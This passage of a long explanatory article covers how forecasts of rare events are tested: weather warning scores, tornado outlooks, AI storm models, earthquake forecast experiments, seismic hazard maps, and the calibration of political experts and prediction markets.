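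EDI and SEDI both run from −1 to 1, with 0 for random forecasts. For a forecaster with a hit rate of 55 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, ln H is −0.60 and ln F is −3.00, so EDI is 2.40/3.60 ≈ 0.67. SEDI also includes ln 0.95 ≈ −0.05 and ln 0.45 ≈ −0.80, so it is 3.15/4.44 ≈ 0.71. Ferro and Stephenson compare such a forecaster at base rates of 30 and 10 percent. The table also shows the same calculation for 1 percent.

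| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat score | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| EDS | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| EDI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SEDI | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Forecast events that happen | 82.5% | 55% | 10% |

The new indices stay constant because they depend only on H and F. This helps a service tell whether its forecasters have improved or just had a stormier year. But someone deciding whether to act on a warning needs the bottom row, which the indices leave out.

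These indices also do not measure calibration. Ferro and Stephenson recommend adjusting the warning threshold until the forecaster predicts the event as often as it happens, then calculating the index and reporting the original bias separately. The Eskdalemuir forecasts predicted rainfall above 4 millimetres about 10 percent less often than it occurred, and the adjustment removes this error before the index is calculated.

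Without the adjustment, over-forecasting can still raise EDI. Suppose the forecaster in the table starts warning much more readily, which raises the hit rate from 55 to 96 percent and the false-alarm rate from 5 to 50 percent. EDI rises from 0.67 to 0.89, although the forecaster now warns on about half of all days. SEDI falls slightly, from 0.71 to 0.68, so it is the safer choice. ECMWF, the European weather centre, reports that researchers have used SEDI to verify rain forecasts from ECMWF and the Met Office.

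The indices require as many events as any other measure. Ferro and Stephenson's formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the EDI of 0.67 at a base rate of 10 percent if the record contains 100 events. With 10 events, the standard error is about 0.17, and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.99.

### Two and five percent on a map

Forecasters at the US Storm Prediction Center state probabilities in their tornado outlook maps, so their calibration can be tested. Herman and colleagues checked 2,922 of these daily outlooks, covering 2009 to 2016. They laid a grid over the country, read the stated probability at each point, and counted a point as hit if anyone reported a tornado within 40 kilometres that day. About 1,200 points spaced 80 kilometres apart cover the contiguous United States, so eight years give some 3.5 million forecasts, the vast majority of which are zero.

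When Herman and colleagues gave each point the value of the innermost line around it, tornadoes occurred more than 10 percent of the time where forecasters had stated 5 percent. The forecasts looked much better calibrated when the team used a finer grid and interpolated between the lines, though the lowest probabilities were slightly too high.

Staff at the centre reached a more favourable conclusion. In *Relating Convective Mode Information to SPC Tornado Outlook Verification*, Dean, Thompson and Smith took all the areas outlined at each probability from 2006 to 2017 and calculated what fraction of their total area was near a tornado. The fractions were fairly close to the stated probabilities. They used more years than Herman and colleagues and included outlooks issued at all times of day, and either difference may explain some of the disagreement.

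Neither check covers probabilities below 2 percent. Forecasters draw no lower line, and Herman and colleagues had to treat everything outside the lines as zero. A place with a real chance of 0.5 percent can therefore only get a forecast of zero or one at least four times too high. The lowest line for hail and wind is 5 percent.

Camporeale and Berger found that space weather forecasters' probabilities for X-class solar flares generally exceeded the observed frequencies, especially for forecasts above 20 percent.

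### One storm, five hundred grid points

Pooling forecasts over many places produces very large samples, but neighbouring forecasts succeed or fail together. On the finer grid, where points are about 3 kilometres apart, a single tornado report counts as an event at roughly 500 points. Herman and colleagues therefore treated two forecasts on the same day as independent only if the 40-kilometre circles around them did not overlap. They treated forecasts on different days as independent.

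This correction accounts for the overlap, but not for the fact that one weather system can produce tornadoes hundreds of kilometres apart. This seems to matter, because Dean and colleagues found that on most days with a 2 or 5 percent area, tornadoes affected a smaller share of that area than forecast, and on a few days they affected a far larger share.

For example, suppose forecasters outline a 5 percent area containing 100 well-separated points on each of ten days. Tornadoes hit 2 points on each of nine days and 32 on the tenth, for a total of 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. The standard error would be 0.7 percentage points if the points were independent, but the variation between days gives a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The effective sample size is therefore about 59, not 1,000, and forecasters could not use this record to distinguish a true rate of 5 percent from one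 of 8 percent.

*A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts* (2022) compares a machine-learning system with the centre's human forecasters without correcting for the dependence between forecasts, because its record was already short. Its main comparison also counts every probability below 15 percent as 7.5 percent, so it can't show whether the system distinguishes 1 percent from 10 percent.

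### Swiss heatwaves

Forecasters can also derive probabilities of severe weather from full distributions of temperature or rain, and verifiers can assess those distributions with the threshold-weighted scores described earlier. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) did this for extreme heat in Switzerland in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, using about 150,000 forecast-observation pairs for each lead time from 149 stations over the summers of 2014 to 2020.

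They compared three forecasts. The climatological forecast used only each station's temperatures over a recent 45-day window. The other two were the Swiss weather service's set of 21 computer simulations and a statistically corrected version of those simulations. The table shows average energy scores for three-day temperature forecasts, where lower is better. The energy score extends the CRPS to several days at once, and the last three columns give its weighted versions for the official Swiss heat levels.

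| Forecast | All temperatures | Level 2 (2.4% of cases) | Level 3 (0.45%) | Level 4 (0.04%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatological | 4.44 | 0.083 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| Simulations | 2.02 | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.0041 |
| Corrected simulations | 1.76 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |

Level 4 means that the daily average temperature stays at or above 27°C for three days. The climatological forecast is by far the worst overall but has the best score for level 4. It gave such heat almost no chance and was nearly always right, as a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would be. But the weighted score is proper, unlike percent correct, so the result also reveals a fault in the simulations, which predicted very hot days too often and made them too hot. The correction reduced both errors without removing them.

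The evidence for level 4 is limited because, at a frequency of 0.04 percent, 150,000 cases include only about 60 events, and many of these probably belong to the same few heatwaves. To allow for this dependence in time, Allen and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the record in 30-day blocks. At level 4, the climatological forecast improved on the raw simulations by 71 to 96 percent, and the corrected simulations improved on them by 66 to 85 percent. These ranges overlap, so it is unclear which of the two was better.

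### AI models and extreme storms

Forecasters increasingly use AI models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) tested one such model, StormScope, against WoFS, a system based on physical simulation. It divided the map into squares 33 kilometres wide and compared the two systems' forecasts of whether radar echoes would exceed 40 or 55 decibels. The higher level indicates very heavy rain or hail.

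StormScope's advantage over the first hour was larger for stronger echoes, although both systems did worse on these than on weaker ones. Two hours ahead, WoFS had a slightly better hit rate, but each system caught about 10 percent or fewer of the strongest echoes. Both overestimated the probabilities over the first three hours, but StormScope was better calibrated throughout, particularly for the strongest echoes.

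Each system's probabilities came from 16 alternative forecasts. If the probability at a point is just the share of forecasts in which the event happens, the smallest value above zero is 1/16, or 6.25 percent. To give a probability of 1 percent, a service would have to run many more forecasts, pool results from neighbouring places or fit a smooth distribution.

"Extreme" can also mean something fairly common. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) tests forecasts of the conditions that produce tornadoes at 525 grid points around Oklahoma, from one to seven days ahead. For most quantities, it counts the top quarter of values as extreme, a base rate of about 25 percent. This tests whether a model can locate the most dangerous conditions in the region, not whether it can forecast a one-in-a-thousand-days event.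 Neither test covers record-breaking weather, which is likely to be harder for models that learn from past data because that data contains no examples of it.

### Why weather is a favourable case

Tornadoes are rare at any one place but common across a continent. Dean and colleagues used 21,170 US tornado records from 2003 to 2017, about 1,400 a year, though a tornado that crossed a county line has more than one record. The outcome of a daily outlook is known within about 24 hours, so a weather service can check thousands of forecasts before its methods have changed much.

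Pooling those forecasts makes sense only if the events and the way people record them stay much the same. Storm physics does stay much the same, but recording practices may change. In January 2010 the US National Weather Service raised the minimum size for severe hail from 0.75 to 1 inch, which considerably reduced the number of reports. If forecasters had kept giving their old probabilities, those probabilities would have suddenly looked too high. Records can also miss events. Finley had complained that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to catch every tornado. Herman and colleagues still had to assume that no report meant no tornado, which makes forecasts look too high where tornadoes go unseen.

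Pooling forecasts nationwide can also hide regional differences in what a 5 percent forecast means. Herman and colleagues found that the outlooks improved on the local base rate most in the central and northern Great Plains and the Midwest. In much of the West, southern Texas and the Atlantic Southeast, the outlooks often did worse than the base rate. People there could have been better off using the base rate instead, even if the outlooks' probabilities were right on average nationwide.

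## How are earthquake forecasts and hazard maps tested when large earthquakes are rare?

Seismologists have far fewer events to test forecasts against than weather services do. From 2011 to 2020, 40 earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more struck California and its surroundings, and only one exceeded magnitude 7. With so few events, modellers who already know what happened can easily adjust a model until it fits. Seismologists therefore put most trust in prospective tests, in which they fix the forecasts and the rules before the earthquakes happen.

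The first large test of this kind was the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment in California. Research groups submitted their forecasts before 1 January 2006 and could not change them during the following five years. *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* by Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017) describes the set-up. The organisers divided California and a one-degree border around it into cells 0.1 degrees (roughly 10 kilometres) on each side, and divided magnitudes from 4.95 upwards into steps of 0.1. For each combination of cell and magnitude step, modellers stated how many earthquakes they expected.

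The forecasts covered 7,682 cells and 41 magnitude steps, or about 315,000 combinations, and 31 earthquakes occurred in the five years. The average chance was therefore about 0.4 percent per cell and one in 10,000 per combination, so almost all the forecast probabilities were small.

RELM grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group that began work in 2007. By 2018 it had four testing centres and was evaluating more than 400 models and model versions (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018, *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*). Participants agree in advance on the region, the earthquake catalogue and the scores. Groups whose forecasts change over time submit their code, and a testing centre runs it.

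These precautions matter because a model can fit past earthquakes better without forecasting later ones better. Researchers combined the best RELM model, which forecasts from the locations of past small earthquakes, with other models and fitted the combinations to the earthquakes of 2006 to 2010. Five combinations did significantly better than the original model on those same earthquakes. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) then tested 16 combinations on earthquakes from the next ten years, and none did significantly better than the original model.

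### The number test

CSEP's simplest test asks whether a model forecast the right total. It assumes that earthquakes occur independently, so that the count follows a Poisson distribution. If a model's expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k earthquakes is

λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

A forecast passes if the actual total lies in the middle 95 percent of this distribution. A forecast of 60 earthquakes in a decade passes if between 45 and 76 occur.

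This range is too narrow because earthquakes trigger other earthquakes. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so a forecast of 60 implies a standard deviation of about 8. Bayona and colleagues found that ten-year counts in California between 1932 and 2010 had a variance of about 314, or a standard deviation of about 18. There were 83 earthquakes in the 1990s, more than twice as many as from 2011 to 2020. A modeller who correctly forecast an average of 60 per decade would fail the Poisson test more than a third of the time.

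CSEP now also uses the negative binomial distribution, which has a separate parameter for the variance. With the historical variance, a forecast of 60 earthquakes passes if between about 30 and 99 occur, a wider range than the Poisson test allows. All 22 forecasts that Bayona and colleagues tested on the 2011–2020 earthquakes were too high and failed the Poisson test, and only a few passed the negative binomial test. They attribute the failures mainly to a quiet decade.

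The choice of distribution made an even bigger difference in the most recent results. In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) compared next-day forecasts from 21 models, which CSEP had generated every midnight between 2007 and 2018, with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. Only 2 of the 21 models passed the Poisson number test, but 20 passed the negative binomial one. The wider distribution makes the test less likely to reject good models, but also less likely to reject poor ones. One model that passed had forecast about 44 percent too many earthquakes.

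### Where the earthquakes happen

The spatial test checks whether earthquakes struck where a model put them. The tester first scales the forecast so that its total matches the actual number of earthquakes, then adds up the logarithm of the Poisson probability over all cells:

Σ (−λ + k ln λ − ln k!).

The tester then simulates 10,000 sets of earthquakes from the forecast and calculates the same sum for each. The forecast fails if the sum for the observed earthquakes is lower than about 95 percent of the simulated sums. A likelihood test does the same for every combination of cell and magnitude.

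Clustered earthquakes also distort this test. On 28 December 2016, three earthquakes of about magnitude 5.5 struck the same cell near Hawthorne, Nevada. The best RELM model scored about −20 for that cell, which corresponds to roughly 0.0025 expected earthquakes. If earthquakes were independent, the chance of three would be about one in 400 million, but the second and third were much more likely once the first had happened. Over the whole decade, the six cells with more than one earthquake accounted for 39 percent of this model's total penalty.

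Bayona, Savran and colleagues therefore also tested the forecasts only on whether each cell had any earthquakes. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), and the penalty for the Hawthorne cell drops from 20 to about 6. Most of the forecasts still failed, including the best RELM model, so clustering was not their only problem. The daily forecasts did better, with 15 of 21 passing a similar test. *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, by Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, found that no model described spatial clustering adequately over ten years, though the ranking of the models was stable.

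The Poisson formula can be useful for ranking forecasts even when earthquakes cluster. If the true average number in a cell is m, the expected score for forecasting λ is −λ + m ln λ plus a constant. This is highest at λ = m however the counts are distributed, so modellers still do best on average by forecasting the true average. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) connects CSEP's method with the general theory of such scores. Clustering does make the pass mark wrong and the ranking noisier.

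### Large earthquakes are still rare

CSEP lowered the minimum magnitude to 3.95 for the daily forecasts, which gave it more earthquakes to test them on, but most of these do no damage. Under the Gutenberg-Richter law, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, so if 597 exceed magnitude 3.95, about 0.6 should exceed magnitude 6.95. One did, the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010. With a single event, the exact 95 percent interval for the expected number runs from 0.03 to 5.6, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a twentieth of the Gutenberg-Richter rate to nine times that rate. All 21 models passed CSEP's test of magnitudes, but this is little evidence about the accuracy of their probabilities for large earthquakes.

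Every model available at the time also forecast too few earthquakes on the days when four major sequences began, including El Mayor–Cucapah. This is another example of the forecaster's dilemma and isn't a reason to reject the models. The following days are a better test because the forecasts could then be updated with data from the first earthquake. In three of the four sequences, more than 80 percent of the models were consistent with the daily counts over the next two weeks. For El Mayor–Cucapah, the forecasts stayed too low for another two days. Aftershock models can raise the probability of an earthquake by a factor of 100 to 1,000, according to Schorlemmer and colleagues, so they have considerable resolution even though most of their probabilities remain small.

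### A score that rewards disagreement

CSEP also compares models with one another. One of its methods was the parimutuel gambling score, named after the betting system used at racecourses. It appealed to seismologists because it allows modellers to skip some cells and needs no separate reference model. Each forecaster bets on every cell, and those who gave what happened a higher probability than the average forecaster win money from the others. If forecaster i states pᵢ and the average forecast is p̄, the reward is

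pᵢ/p̄ − 1 if an earthquake happens
(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if it does not.

If the true probability is p, the expected reward is

(pᵢ − p̄)(p − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper when three or more forecasters take part. When the average forecast is too high, the second bracket is negative, so forecasters score better the further their forecast is below the average, even if it is below the true value.

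Suppose the true probability is 0.001, and three forecasters state 0, 0.001 and 0.005. The average is 0.002.

| Forecast | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0010 |
| 0.001 (correct) | +0.0005 |
| 0.005 | −0.0015 |

The forecaster who calls the earthquake impossible expects twice the reward of the one who states the correct probability. The bias can also favor forecasts that are too high. If the third forecaster states 0 instead of 0.005, any forecast between 0.001 and 0.002 has a higher expected reward than the correct one.

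With only two forecasters the score is proper, because the average lies halfway between their forecasts and the forecaster closer to the true probability has the higher expected score. But seismologists have also used it to compare several models with a common reference, which makes it improper again. If the true probability is 0.001 and the reference forecast is 0.004, a forecast of zero has an expected score of 0.0010 and the correct forecast has 0.0009. Serafini and colleagues recommend the Brier or logarithmic score instead, since neither depends on other people's forecasts.

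### Ten thousand cells

A proper score favors the true probabilities on average, but using it to choose between two forecasts may take a lot of data. In the earlier comparison of forecasts of 0.001 and a third of that over 10,000 cells, Serafini and colleagues declare a winner only if the 95 percent interval for the difference in scores excludes zero.

We can check their cut-offs by hand. The Brier score favours the higher forecast if the true rate is above the midpoint of the two forecasts, which is 0.000667, or 6.67 cells in 10,000. If 12 cells have earthquakes, the exact interval for the expected number starts at 6.2, so it includes 6.67 and neither forecast wins. With 13 cells, the interval starts at 6.9, so the higher forecast wins. The interval ends at 5.6 with one cell and at 7.2 with two, so the lower forecast wins only with zero or one.

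If 0.001 is correct, the test has only about a one in five chance of showing this. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 60,000 cells. The logarithmic score requires one fewer cell with an earthquake because its break-even point is lower, at 6.07 cells.

The gambling score does much worse here. With a reference forecast of 0.005, it favours the higher forecast only if more than 24 cells have earthquakes, and the lower one only if fewer than 9 do. If the true probability is 0.001, it picks the wrong forecast 33 percent of the time and almost never picks the right one.

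Real cells are not independent, so even 60,000 may be too few. *On the Testing of Seismicity Models* (Molchan, 2011) suggests using coarser, physically meaningful divisions, because seismologists can test a few broad features of a forecast more efficiently than thousands of cells.

### What a hazard map claims

Engineers usually need to know how strongly the ground will shake at a building site, and they get this from a seismic hazard map. A typical map gives each place a level of shaking that has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Mapmakers calculate it by adding up the contributions of all the earthquakes that could affect the site, allowing for their size, distance and frequency. This gives a yearly rate ν at which shaking exceeds any given level. As in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment of Palghar District, Maharashtra, India* (2026), they usually convert this rate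 into a probability over T years with the Poisson model:

P = 1 − e^(−νT).

A 10 percent chance in 50 years corresponds to an annual rate ν of 0.0021, or once in 475 years. A 2 percent chance in 50 years corresponds to an annual rate of about 0.0004, or once in 2,475 years.

Nobody can check such a claim at a single site within a lifetime. If the 10 percent figure is correct, 50 years will most likely pass without shaking above the level. Rejecting the figure as too high would take about 1,420 years without an exceedance.

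### Trading sites for years

A hazard map can be tested at many sites at once. If 100 sites each have a 10 percent chance of strong shaking in 50 years, about 10 should have it in that time. This gives 5,000 site-years of evidence, but the sites are not independent, because one earthquake can shake many of them. Suppose the 100 sites lie in ten regions, and any earthquake that strongly shakes one site strongly shakes its whole region. Then, even if the map is correct, there is a 35 percent chance that no site has strong shaking and a 7 percent chance that 30 or more do. If the sites were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in ten million.

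Real sites fall between these extremes. Some sites shake more than others at the same distance from an earthquake, and neighbouring sites tend to shake more or less than expected together. *A Multi-Model Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Risk Assessment and Retrofit Planning* (2025) uses correlations that decay over a length of about 18 to 32 kilometres for earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 7. Placing sites further apart than that reduces this correlation, but one large earthquake can still shake all of them.

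Schorlemmer and colleagues report that tests at a single site have very little power, so only a regional map can be tested meaningfully. In a pilot study, two members of CSEP compared the last four US national maps with recorded shaking. The maps fitted the records in the central and eastern United States. In California, they fitted the records of peak acceleration but overpredicted slower shaking with a period of one second. The comparison is weak evidence for or against the maps, because the recording period was short compared with the 475 or 2,475 years that such maps refer to.

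Historical accounts of damage cover much longer periods. *A new probabilistic shift away from seismic hazard reality in Italy?* (2014) compared several maps with Italian records of severe shaking (intensity VIII or more). Shaking exceeded the levels on three 475-year maps in 4.4, 0.1 and 4.5 percent of cases, compared with the 10 percent expected in the paper. It never exceeded the levels on two 2,475-year maps, compared with an expected 2 percent. The paper concludes that the maps greatly exaggerate the hazard and favours a rival method, whose adjusted maps had their levels exceeded in 11.6 and 1.9 percent of cases.

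These low figures are a reason to investigate whether the maps' hazard estimates are too high, but they do not measure by how much, for two reasons. The paper counted only cases where shaking exceeded the map by at least a full unit of intensity, which leaves out smaller exceedances. Its cases were also records of severe shaking, whereas the maps' 10 percent refers to all 50-year periods at a site, including quiet ones.

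### Rocks that have not fallen

Some rocks provide a much longer record. In parts of California and Nevada, boulders stand so precariously that moderate shaking would topple them, and some have stood for more than 10,000 years. The seismologist James Brune began using them to check hazard maps in the 1990s. If a map implies that shaking strong enough to topple a rock occurs once in 2,475 years on average, the chance that the rock would survive 10,000 years is

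e^(−10,000/2,475) ≈ 1.8 percent.

One precariously balanced rock can therefore be strong evidence that a map overestimates the hazard. Anna Rood and colleagues used such rocks on the central Californian coast to rule out some versions of a hazard model and roughly halved the uncertainty in its estimates (*Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, 2020).

However, geologists can find only the rocks that are still standing. Suppose there were once 50 such rocks at independent sites, and each had a 1.8 percent chance of surviving. The chance that at least one would still be standing is about 60 percent, so finding one would prove little. Geologists also need to know how long a rock has been precarious, since soil may have supported it for most of its history. And a standing rock can show only that a map overestimates the hazard, so this method can't detect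 underestimates.

### Did Tohoku refute the maps?

The most prominent criticism of hazard maps is that they show too little hazard in places where destructive earthquakes later strike. In March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Tohoku coast of Japan caused a tsunami, and nearly 20,000 people died or went missing. In *Why Earthquake Hazard Maps Often Fail and What to Do About It* (2012), Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu pointed out that this earthquake struck an area that hazard maps had shown as relatively safe, as did the earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008 and in Haiti in 2010. They argued that the history of large earthquakes is almost always too short to show where the next ones will occur, so mapmakers fill the gaps with their preconceptions. They called for objective tests, including comparisons with a simple map that spreads the hazard evenly across a region.

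Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda replied in *Have Recent Earthquakes Exposed Flaws in, or Misunderstandings of, Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis?* (2012) that the critics had misunderstood what the maps mean. A low probability does not guarantee safety, so a damaging earthquake in a low-probability area does not contradict the map.

Hanks and colleagues have the better statistical argument. If the world contained 1,000 independent areas where strong shaking should occur once in 2,475 years, about four would experience it every decade even if all the maps were correct. Three surprises in four years would be unremarkable with 1,000 such areas but highly suspicious with 100. Stein and colleagues' list of disasters cannot be used to tell which number is closer to the truth, because it leaves out all the low-hazard areas where nothing happened.

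But Tohoku did show that part of the official Japanese model was wrong. The model had not allowed for a magnitude 9 earthquake on that part of the fault, and as Schorlemmer and colleagues note, one earthquake is enough to refute a model in which it is impossible. This error is a good reason to doubt the limits that mapmakers set on earthquake size elsewhere. It does not show that the map's probabilities of shaking were wrong everywhere, since smaller earthquakes can also cause strong shaking at a given site.

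A hazard model contains two kinds of uncertainty. Even someone who knew the true frequency of strong shaking could not say when it would happen, and experts disagree about the frequency. Mapmakers usually publish an average of the experts' models. Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan argue in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (2014) that a test should use the whole range of frequencies the experts consider possible. If the observations are very unlikely even given that range, the model has what they call an ontological error, meaning that the truth lies outside what the experts allowed for.

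Suppose experts think the chance of strong shaking in 50 years is 2, 8 or 20 percent at every site in a region, and find the three equally likely. The published average is 10 percent. Strong shaking then occurs at 9 of 40 independent sites. If the chance were exactly 10 percent, 9 or more would happen only 1.5 percent of the time, and a tester would reject the map. Under the experts' full range, the probability is

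(0.0 + 0.4 + 40.7)/3 ≈ 14 percent,

so the tester would not reject the model, but should now favour the 20 percent estimate.

This approach is fair to mapmakers who state their uncertainty beforehand, but it makes a vague model hard to refute. If the experts had allowed for anything from 0 to 100 percent, no number of exceedances would have counted against them. A building code based on the published 10 percent would still have been too weak if the true figure was 20 percent.

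Marzocchi and Jordan also require testers to specify which sites and periods they consider comparable, because testers can only measure a frequency across such a set. Wenchuan, Haiti and Tohoku don't form one, because critics chose them after the earthquakes had happened. A tester could instead list every area that current maps show as low-hazard and count how many experience strong shaking over the coming decades.

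## How often do events that forecasters and markets call nearly impossible happen?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for almost 20 years, compared them with what happened, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15 percent of the events that experts considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they considered certain did not. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* also gives the 15 percent figure and reports that the study covered 82,361 predictions by 284 experts.

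The figure is less damning than it sounds, because the events were fairly ordinary. In *Expert Political Judgment*, experts rated three possible outcomes for each question from 0 to 10, with the ratings totaling 10. Since one of the three had to happen, the average outcome had a one in three chance. One question asked whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between, and an expert who gave strong growth a zero was ruling out something quite common.

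The lowest rating above zero was equivalent to 10 percent, so someone who thought an event had a 3 percent chance would presumably have answered zero. Even if every zero meant 5 percent, a frequency of 15 percent would be three times the forecast. But if "nearly impossible" includes ratings of 10 percent, the error could be less than twofold.

People usually quote the 15 percent without the number of forecasts behind it, so its precision is unknown. If those forecasts carried as much information as 200 independent ones, the 95 percent interval would run from about 10 to 21 percent. Summarising the study in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock says that when experts were 90 percent confident, they were right about 70 percent of the time.

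### Nuclear weapons and borders

The project also included some longer-range forecasts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Both groups forecast which countries would declare nuclear weapons, and the second also forecast which borders would change. The organisers told them to round any probability below 5 percent down to zero, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. The table covers every forecast below 50 percent, including many that were not small.

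| Topic | Forecasters | Forecasts below 50% | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 792 | 18 | 2.3% |
| | Others | 1,711 | 65 | 3.8% |
| Borders | Specialists | 1,066 | 96 | 9.0% |
| | Others | 2,238 | 214 | 9.6% |

These 5,807 forecasts cover very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and only 9 of the 40 border questions ended in a change within 25 years. With each border question counted once, the 95 percent interval for the rate of border changes is 11 to 38 percent.

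People used the same scale for both topics, but their forecasts were on average too high for nuclear weapons and too low for borders. The underestimate for borders was statistically significant only over five years.

### Certainty in the tournaments

Forecasters in the US intelligence community's tournaments could give any percentage and received regular scores. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. On average, the volunteers were 65.4 percent sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3 percent of the time.

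Their most confident forecasts were worse. Outcomes they gave 95 percent happened 90 percent of the time, and outcomes they gave 100 percent happened only 84 percent of the time. Most questions had two possible answers, so giving one 100 percent meant giving the other zero. Outcomes that forecasters called impossible therefore happened roughly 16 percent of the time, more often than outcomes they put at 5 percent, which happened about 10 percent of the time.

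Forecasters expressed certainty in about 38,600 forecasts, and about 6,200 of those were wrong. If the forecasts were independent, the 95 percent interval for the error rate would be 15.6 to 16.4 percent. If they carried only as much information as 344 independent forecasts, one for each question, the interval would be about 12 to 20 percent.

Moore and colleagues found that claims of certainty did worst soon after a question opened. The organisers had tried to choose events with a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening, so anyone who ruled out an outcome in the first few days was also disagreeing with the question writers. An hour of training combined with teamwork cut average overconfidence from 4.3 to 0.7 percentage points, but accuracy still dropped among the most confident forecasts.

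### One surprise, forty forecasts

Public forecasting platforms have large records, but the counts are misleading because many people answer the same question. *Is there any information on how well-calibrated the community predictions are*, a post about the early years of Metaculus, examined users' 3,723 final predictions on 71 questions. Of the predictions at 1 percent, about 40 percent were for events that happened.

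When many users forecast the same question, a single event could make the observed frequency 40 times the forecast. Suppose users make 100 predictions of 1 percent, with 60 spread over ten questions where nothing happens and 40 on one question where the event occurs. The event then occurs for 40 percent of the predictions but only one of the 11 questions. The 95 percent interval for one event in 11 runs from 0.2 to 41 percent, which includes 1 percent. The post gives no error bars for the individual predictions because they are so strongly correlated. The median predictions on the same questions showed no obvious problem at low probabilities.

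Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) reached the opposite conclusion from the first 48 questions to resolve, reporting that users were well calibrated, especially at low probabilities. But its chart used only "the better predictors". If Metaculus identified them by their scores on the same questions, it would have tended to exclude anyone who had given 1 percent to an event that happened. Neither record is enough to determine how good the users' 1 percent forecasts were.

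Repeated forecasts by one person on the same question cause the same problem, since they all share one outcome. Forecasts made near the end of a question also make the platform look more accurate, because by then the answer is often obvious. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* avoids both problems by taking one forecast per question, a quarter of the way through the question's life. Anyone checking calibration on Good Judgment Open, where forecasts of 0 and 100 percent are common, would need a similar rule.

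The width of the lowest group also affects measured calibration. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis of 7,661 markets from April 2026, reports excellent calibration at the extremes. It compared outcomes in the 0 to 5 percent group with an expected rate for the group, and a commenter objected that it should have used the group's average price. If 1,000 markets in that group have an average price of 0.5 percent, calibrated prices imply 5 events, while the group's midpoint of 2.5 percent implies 25. Using the midpoint would therefore make accurate prices look five times too high.

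Prices on Manifold, where people trade with play money, seem to overstate the chance that events will happen. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) found that prices overstated the chance of "yes" by about 8 percentage points on average three days after a market opened, and by about 1 point three days before it ended. But the analysis excluded markets that lasted less than a week. A market on whether something will happen by December usually ends early only if it happens, so this rule removes more "yes" than "no" outcomes and makes prices look too high. The author accepted a commenter's criticism of the filters. The 8-point figure is an average over all prices, so it doesn't show how often events priced below 5 percent happened.

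### The favourite-longshot bias

At racecourses, people who bet on outsiders lose more of their money on average than people who bet on favourites. Researchers have documented this favourite-longshot bias since the 1940s. On a prediction market, a contract that costs P and pays $1 with probability f has an average return of

f/P − 1.

Buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 40 percent of their money on average if 3 percent of those contracts pay out, while buyers of 95-cent contracts gain only about 3 percent if 98 percent of theirs pay out.

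Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, measured the bias on Kalshi using 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events up to April 2025. They took the last price before each market closed and earlier prices at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days. This gave them 106,209 prices of 10 cents or less. Buyers at those prices lost more than 60 percent of their money on average, so the events happened less than half as often as the prices implied.

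Many of these prices come from the same contract, and contracts on the same event are also related. Bürgi and colleagues allow for both when they fit a straight line to the difference between outcomes and prices. The line implies that a "yes" contract priced at 5 cents has a 3.4 percent chance of paying out, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 percentage points. Buyers at that price would expect to lose only about 31 percent of their stake, which suggests that the cheapest contracts account for much of the average loss. The line can't be used to estimate the chances for those contracts, because it implies a negative probability at 1 cent.

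Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias weakened in 2025, because the line became flatter. But their figures imply that a 5-cent contract had a 3.3 percent chance of paying out in 2025, compared with 3.4 percent in 2024, so the bias did not weaken at the low end.

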